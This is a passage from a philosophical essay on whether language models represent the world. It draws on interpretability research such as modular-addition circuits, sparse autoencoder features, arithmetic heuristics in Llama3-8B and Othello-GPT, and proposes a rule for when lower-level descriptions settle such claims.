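The requirement about training is harder to meet. Patrick Butlin (2021) doubted that next-token prediction could give a model's states the function of carrying information about the world. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The smallest breed of dog is the". A state that tracks which word people usually write next would do as well as one that tracks the sizes of dogs, so training would not favour the second.

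Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that after training chatbots to predict text, developers train them to be helpful, harmless and accurate, and whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is. If a state survives this further training because it helps the model give true answers, it has acquired a function that involves the world. They also suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough to give a state such a function in a formal domain such as a board game, where tracking the board is a good way to predict the next move.

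The reply is strongest where developers can check answers against the facts. Where they rely on people's ratings, training rewards answers the raters believe, so a state that tracked common opinion about dogs would often do as well as one that tracked dogs. Giving the model a camera wouldn't solve this by itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that takes images as input might represent only patterns of pixels unless it was also trained in the right way. They find robots more interesting when training selects their internal states for helping them act successfully in the world.

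### When a map inside a model is a map of the world

Another approach starts from the fact that some models contain structures that resemble structures in the world. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that three language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, with similar colours close together. The match was modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

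Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, warns that such matches are easy to find. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match could also be a side effect of learning something else. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar ways partly because the colours are similar, so a model that had learned only how people use colour words would also roughly reproduce the similarities between the colours.

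For Williams, a structure inside a model represents a structure in the world only if the model exploits the match between them. One requirement is that later processing must respond to the relations inside the model, and there is some evidence that it does. Merullo and colleagues found that models get from a country's name to its capital partly by adding a particular vector. The vector that takes "Poland" to "Warsaw" could also take "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", although adding it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

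The model's success must also depend on how well its internal relations match those in the world, which we can't assess without knowing what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news hardly spreads. A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. The model's weights, arithmetic and voltages are the same before and after the move, so people can agree about all of them and still disagree about which task training gave the model. Williams thinks that a model trained only on prediction has the task of producing probable text, while one trained on human feedback can acquire the task of giving true answers.

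That doesn't settle which structure the model uses to do its task. A model might predict text by first working out the real capital and then adjusting its answer if the writer seems bad at geography. The city people mention most often with a country is not always its capital, as with Sydney and Australia or Lagos and Nigeria, so Williams suggests an experiment: adjust a model's activations to match the real capitals more closely, separately adjust them to match the most common word pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

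A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues did part of this. They pushed models' activations for cities away from the values that matched the cities' real locations, and the models became much worse at naming the right country. But they didn't make the corresponding change for word statistics. They also scored the answers for truth, although their models had been through only the prediction stage of training. The result gives some support to the view that the models represent places, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

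### Concepts that people don't have

A model may represent the world without dividing it up as we do. Freiesleben first wondered whether networks were just estimators of conditional probabilities. The evidence suggested that they estimate these well, but it didn't show which concepts they use to do so. An image classifier could distinguish sweaters from shoes by their shapes, pleats and laces, a texture that people ignore, or the background.

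Researchers can reuse parts of a trained network for new tasks, so networks must learn some patterns that are useful beyond their original training data. But noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors often come from patterns that people don't use but that do predict the right answer in ordinary photographs. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the content of a language model's states may be partly or even wholly alien, although its training data comes from people. Our dog feature might therefore represent a category that no language has a word for.

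Freiesleben is more sceptical about claims that single units represent human concepts. To represent a concept, a unit should be active when the concept applies, and removing it should damage the network's ability to use the concept. A 2017 study of image classifiers compared the part of a picture that activated a unit with the part where people had marked the concept. The best examples it showed had an overlap of only 30 per cent, and a unit needed just 4 per cent to count as a detector. In one network, 37 units counted as detectors of aeroplanes. A follow-up study found that removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, though in one case by 50 per cent.

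These are good reasons to distrust the labels on those units, but weaker evidence about the whole network, because a concept could depend on many units together. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 aeroplane units would make little difference, but the figures don't show this. The later work on addition in Llama came closer to meeting the standard, since removing a small set of entries destroyed most of the model's ability to add.

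### Complex content in a simple format

A model could also represent the same things we do but in a different format, just as a map and written directions can describe the same route. Klein accepts that language models represent even grammatical structure. The argument mentioned earlier, that they use simpler formats than people do, depends on the order in which information can move through a transformer.

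At each layer, a transformer has one vector for every token in the text. In most language models, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Klein gives two example sentences, "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, which is about how you appear to fish. A reader can't tell which it is until after the word "you", and by then the model can't change its vector for "fish". A diagram of the sentence's grammar would need to connect the later words to "fish" and revise its role. Klein concludes that the model's format is no richer than an ordered list.

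Klein admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because the vector for each later word could contain a description of the whole sentence so far, including the corrected role of "fish". Klein sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, but research on circuits gives some reason to think it might. Millière and Buckner report that researchers have found circuits for grammatical relations between distant words, such as the relation between "what" and "eat" in "What did the dog eat?" These circuits show that later vectors can gather information about the structure of a sentence, but they don't show that the vectors store it in anything like a diagram.

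Even if Klein is right, language models could still have concepts. The generality constraint is about which thoughts a system can have, not how it stores them. A model that could combine "dog" with every other concept it had would meet the constraint even if it used only lists. Klein compares people and language models to hummingbirds and honey possums, which separately evolved long tongues because both feed on nectar. People and models have both learned to continue a conversation, but they may do it in very different ways.

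Klein's argument starts from facts about which vectors can affect which others. Someone who thinks that models have much richer formats can accept all of those facts, but would dispute Klein's further claim that a system built this way can't keep track of a sentence's structure as it processes the sentence.

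## When a change of description level settles the question

Klein draws a conclusion about how language models represent sentences from a low-level fact, the order in which information can move through a transformer. The redescription argument also starts from a low-level fact, that a network only multiplies and adds, but nothing about representation follows from it. We can see why some low-level facts matter and others don't by looking at cases in which someone examined a system more closely and asking how much of the original claim still held.

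### Replies from a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up everything it says. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of a certain length, with the machine's lines written as Block's aunt Bertha might have said them. Each time someone types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

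If you tell this machine that it is raining, it advises you to take an umbrella, but someone who looked inside would find nothing that represents the rain. Many stored conversations mention rain, in many different words, but the machine has no state that they share. If a programmer deleted the advice about umbrellas, the machine would still warn the next person about wet shoes. It does keep a record of what you have typed, and on a lenient view that record represents your words, but it doesn't represent the weather.

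Yetman points out that a table can reproduce any finite function that a system with representations computes. But we can tell the two apart by their behaviour on inputs outside the table, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

Yetman describes a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the codes at random. They then gave every colour a new code but kept the relations between the codes the same, and the model scored 36 per cent. The model is unlikely to have seen the new pairs in training, so a memorised list can't easily explain this result.

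### Features that detect a phrase

Researchers can refute a claim about a feature by finding out what activates it. Several groups have searched language models for "reasoning features", meaning sparse autoencoder features that are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions contain words such as "wait" and "let" unusually often, so a feature that responds only to those words could meet the same criterion.

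Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether words alone were enough to activate candidate reasoning features. They took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most activated each candidate into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates became more active, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23 to 66 per cent showed a large effect.

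Another language model then looked for counterexamples to 248 candidate features that had not responded. It wrote passages that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and it reworded passages of reasoning so that the features stopped responding. Ma and colleagues counted none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Some responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to textbook phrases such as "We are given".

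The passages without reasoning would not have been enough on their own to show that the features don't represent reasoning. A frog's state for flies may also be active when a bee goes past, and text that imitates reasoning might similarly activate a state that represents reasoning. The reworded passages are stronger evidence against this, because they kept the reasoning but the features were not active. We should expect both results if the features detect certain phrases, but we have to treat both as mistakes if the features represent reasoning.

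Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose a passage of reasoning always contributes 1 along the direction for "wait" and 0.1 along each of 100 other directions that vary with its wording, all at right angles to one another. The two parts are equally large, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, the code with the lowest loss reduces every entry by λ/2, or 0.1. This lowers the entry for "wait" to 0.9 and the other hundred to zero.

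The result does not show that the model lacks representations. A feature that responds to "wait" may well represent the word. Ma and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features at once. And a search that allows up to ten rounds of attempts might find counterexamples even to a label that was nearly right.

Pure word detectors also seem to be uncommon. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses strict criteria and finds that fewer than 2 per cent of the features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, respond mainly to one word and its variants. The candidate reasoning features were at particular risk of being word detectors because researchers had chosen them for responding differently to two kinds of text, and the most obvious difference between texts is often their words.

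### Numbers as angles

A closer look at a network sometimes changes our view of what it represents without giving us reason to think it represents nothing. The best-known example comes from modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock, that number is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

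The network turns each number n into an angle wn, where w is 360° × k/113 for some whole number k. It stores the sine and cosine of the angle, and combines two numbers by the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

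On a clock face, with 12 in place of 113 and k = 1, each hour is 30°. The number 10 becomes 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 becomes 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The answer 1 o'clock gets a score of 1, 2 o'clock gets 0.87, and 7 o'clock, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

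If the 113 numbers were placed in order around one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, too close to tell apart reliably. The network therefore uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of these five frequencies from the network's outputs made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five improved them.

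On every circle, 112 is as close to 0 as 1 is, which rules out the guess that the network represents how large the numbers are. The circles represent positions in a cycle instead. But the states still carry information about the numbers, the network still uses that information, and a state could still be wrong by putting a number at the wrong angle.

### From clocks to pizzas

Researchers have since revised much of this account. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that some networks don't add the two angles but take the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of 12 and 2, of 11 and 3, and of 9 and 5 all lie on the line from 1 to 7 through the centre, and all three pairs add up to 2 o'clock. A network can therefore find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. The score becomes

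|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 4 and 10 or 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre. The method can't distinguish these pairs, although their sums differ.

In a network of this type, the new formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the formula for adding angles. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with just one circle, it got 33 per cent of all pairs right and none of the pairs at certain distances apart, as the midpoint account predicts. The full network avoids these failures because numbers that are opposite on one circle aren't opposite on the others.

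*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports the same midpoint pattern in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of adding angles. It concludes that the original clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that all these networks follow one general method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one the sets share. The exact version of this method is the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use approximate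 sets instead. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) adds that single neurons give noisy answers, and that their errors cancel out in something like a majority vote.

These papers disagree about what information the middle states carry. A midpoint, for example, also reflects how far apart the two numbers are, but a sum of angles doesn't. None of the papers gives a reason to think the states carry no information or that the network doesn't use them.

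*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes some networks that learned from data with so many wrong answers that they got only 0.4 per cent of sums right. Their weights still contained a clear pattern of angles. The networks couldn't use this pattern to add, but idealised networks built from it got 95.8 per cent right.

### Many small rules for arithmetic

Language models also do ordinary arithmetic, and some researchers doubt that they have any single method for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", one of its active neurons responds to any subtraction with a result between 150 and 180 and makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns in just one of the two operands.

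About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers are enough for the model to do arithmetic, and 91 per cent of these follow a simple rule. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly splits arithmetic among different features. For 36 + 59, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helps supply the last digit, while other features estimate the size of the sum.

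Many such rules might together represent a number that none of them represents alone. Suppose that one neuron supports every answer between 150 and 180, a second supports every answer that ends in 8, and a third supports every answer that has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two narrow the answer to 158, 168 or 178, and the third narrows it to 158. If McCracken and colleagues are right, networks find the answer in modular addition in much the same way. So the number of rules isn't itself a reason to deny that a model represents the result.

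Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer from the model's activity with a linear probe from about the middle layer onwards, so the activity contains that information. It is less clear how the model uses it. If the combined activity only makes the model print "158", we could just call it a causal mediator.

Researchers could find out more by asking the model whether 226 − 68 is greater than 150, or what the result is after adding 10. If they changed the state for 158 into the one for 168 and all the answers changed to match, they could reasonably say that the state represents the result. If the model instead used separate rules for each question, it would be more like Block's machine, with no shared state behind its answers about 158. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation matter only to that operation, but we can infer little from this about how the model uses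 a result, because it concerns how the model reaches one.

Failures on unusual problems wouldn't show that the model lacks a representation. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Overlooking that it was Noah doesn't show that these people don't know the story. Similarly, language models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry" largely because they received the word as a few chunks rather than as letters.

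How widely a rule has to work also depends on what we want to explain. The language model BERT sometimes judged whether one sentence followed from another by checking whether they used the same words. This rule usually works on common tests, but it wrongly implies that if the dog chased the cat, the cat chased the dog. Yetman argues that BERT's behaviour is robust if we are explaining its success on those tests, but not if we are asking whether it understands language.

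### Local rules in Othello

Lin and colleagues (2024) found rules of this type in Othello-GPT, which learned the board game from lists of moves. One neuron in an early layer follows the rule that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. Neurons in later layers respond to patterns that make particular moves legal.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses decision trees to predict a neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. In one layer, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.8 per cent of cases where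 a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the predictions, but the network must also have other ways of finding legal moves.

These rules update and use the network's representation of the board, although a critic might say that they do what we had credited to that representation. The early neuron's rule changes the network's record of who owns which disc, and the later rules depend on that record. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* retells a story about a crow that calls out legal Othello moves and turns out to keep a grid of seeds that matches the game. If we discovered that the crow moved each seed by a simple habit, we would have learned how it keeps the grid up to date, but the crow would still have a grid.

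The rules also suggest how the network could misrepresent the board. The rule for A4 doesn't check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, or whether D4 completes the line. On its own, this rule would sometimes record a flip that never happened. If the network then predicted moves that would be legal only after that flip, we would have good reason to say it had misrepresented the board.

Still, local rules might replace the board in explaining the network late in the game, when it often computes the legal moves before the full board. Other parts of the network don't fit the rules at all, including circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next. So the right answer may depend on the stage of the game.

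### Multiplications and voltages

The network trained on modular addition also shows why some low-level facts make no difference. Nanda and colleagues divided its training into stages. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, it memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 it built up the circles, though it still failed on new pairs. By about 14,000 it had lost the memorised answers and relied on the circles alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a network can fit its training examples either by memorising them or by learning the rule.

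The network multiplied matrices and the chip held voltages at every stage, so neither fact shows whether the network worked like a table or with angles.

A discovery about a mechanism can leave a claim about representation unchanged. The midpoint method requires the network to double an angle, because the line from 1 to 7 has to lead to the answer 2. Zhong and colleagues went through the outputs of a layer of neurons for every possible input and checked that it doubles the angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explained how the layer does this as a form of numerical integration. We now understand the step better, but its result is still the doubled angle.

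### A rule

These cases suggest that a lower-level description settles whether a state represents something if it shows that a condition on representation fails, or if it predicts new behaviour better than the representational account does. Block's machine has no state that could carry information about the weather from one conversation to another. The networks that learned from wrong answers had a pattern of angles but couldn't use it. In the study of reasoning features, the account on which the features detect certain phrases predicted when they would not activate, while the account on which they represent reasoning did not.

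A rival to a representational account must make different predictions about cases nobody has tried. If accurate prediction alone were enough, the complete list of weights would rule out every representational account, because it predicts everything a network does. But predicting from the weights just repeats the network's own calculation, so the results will agree with whichever account is right. The midpoint formula did make a different prediction from the formula it replaced, since it implied that a network with one circle would fail on nearly opposite numbers.

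The rule leaves open the dispute about arithmetic in language models. This seems right, because nobody yet knows whether the model has a single state for 158 that several tasks use, and the evidence about which neurons take part in subtraction doesn't answer that question.

### Two objections

Some people hold that only physical facts explain anything, so a representational account can never be the better one. They can still accept the rule, because the facts that determine whether a state meets the conditions for representation may all be physical. If they accept this, they can use the rule to decide which claims about representation are true, and treat those as physical claims in a convenient vocabulary.

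A stricter version of the view says that the weights and voltages already explain everything and that facts about angles add nothing. Geiger and colleagues ask what would be left to do if we could record and alter anything in a brain, and note that many philosophers and scientists have thought we would still be far from understanding it. The history of research on modular addition supports them. Researchers had every weight in the network from the start, but they first described its method as adding angles and took several more years to correct that description.

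Even if people could calculate much faster, separate predictions wouldn't show what the cases have in common, just as they didn't for the squirrel's trips to the bird feeder. The trained network gives the right answer for nearly 9,000 pairs it never saw in training, and the circles explain why these answers would go wrong together if someone removed a frequency. An objector who denies that this is an explanation would also have to reject explanations that use temperature.

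Other people think that the choice of level is merely practical, so no discovery could settle anything, and they are partly right. McCracken and colleagues describe the networks for modular addition as following one method, while a more detailed description would distinguish several. Both descriptions can be true, and which one we use depends on whether we care about what the networks share or how they differ. Where two descriptions predict the same behaviour, as with "the first pair differs" and "the first pair has an odd sum", Egan may be right that we choose between them according to our interests.

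But we can't choose whether a feature stays active when someone rewords a passage, or where a network puts the pair 1 and 7. The result is on the rim of the circle if the network adds angles and at the centre if it takes midpoints. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could find out which it does by measuring where the result is.

Our choices affect how we summarise such measurements. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, 45 of the 100 candidate reasoning features respond to inserted words if we count small effects, but only 23 do if we require a large effect. Two people can therefore agree about what each feature does, even if one says that most of them are not word detectors and the other says that nearly half are.
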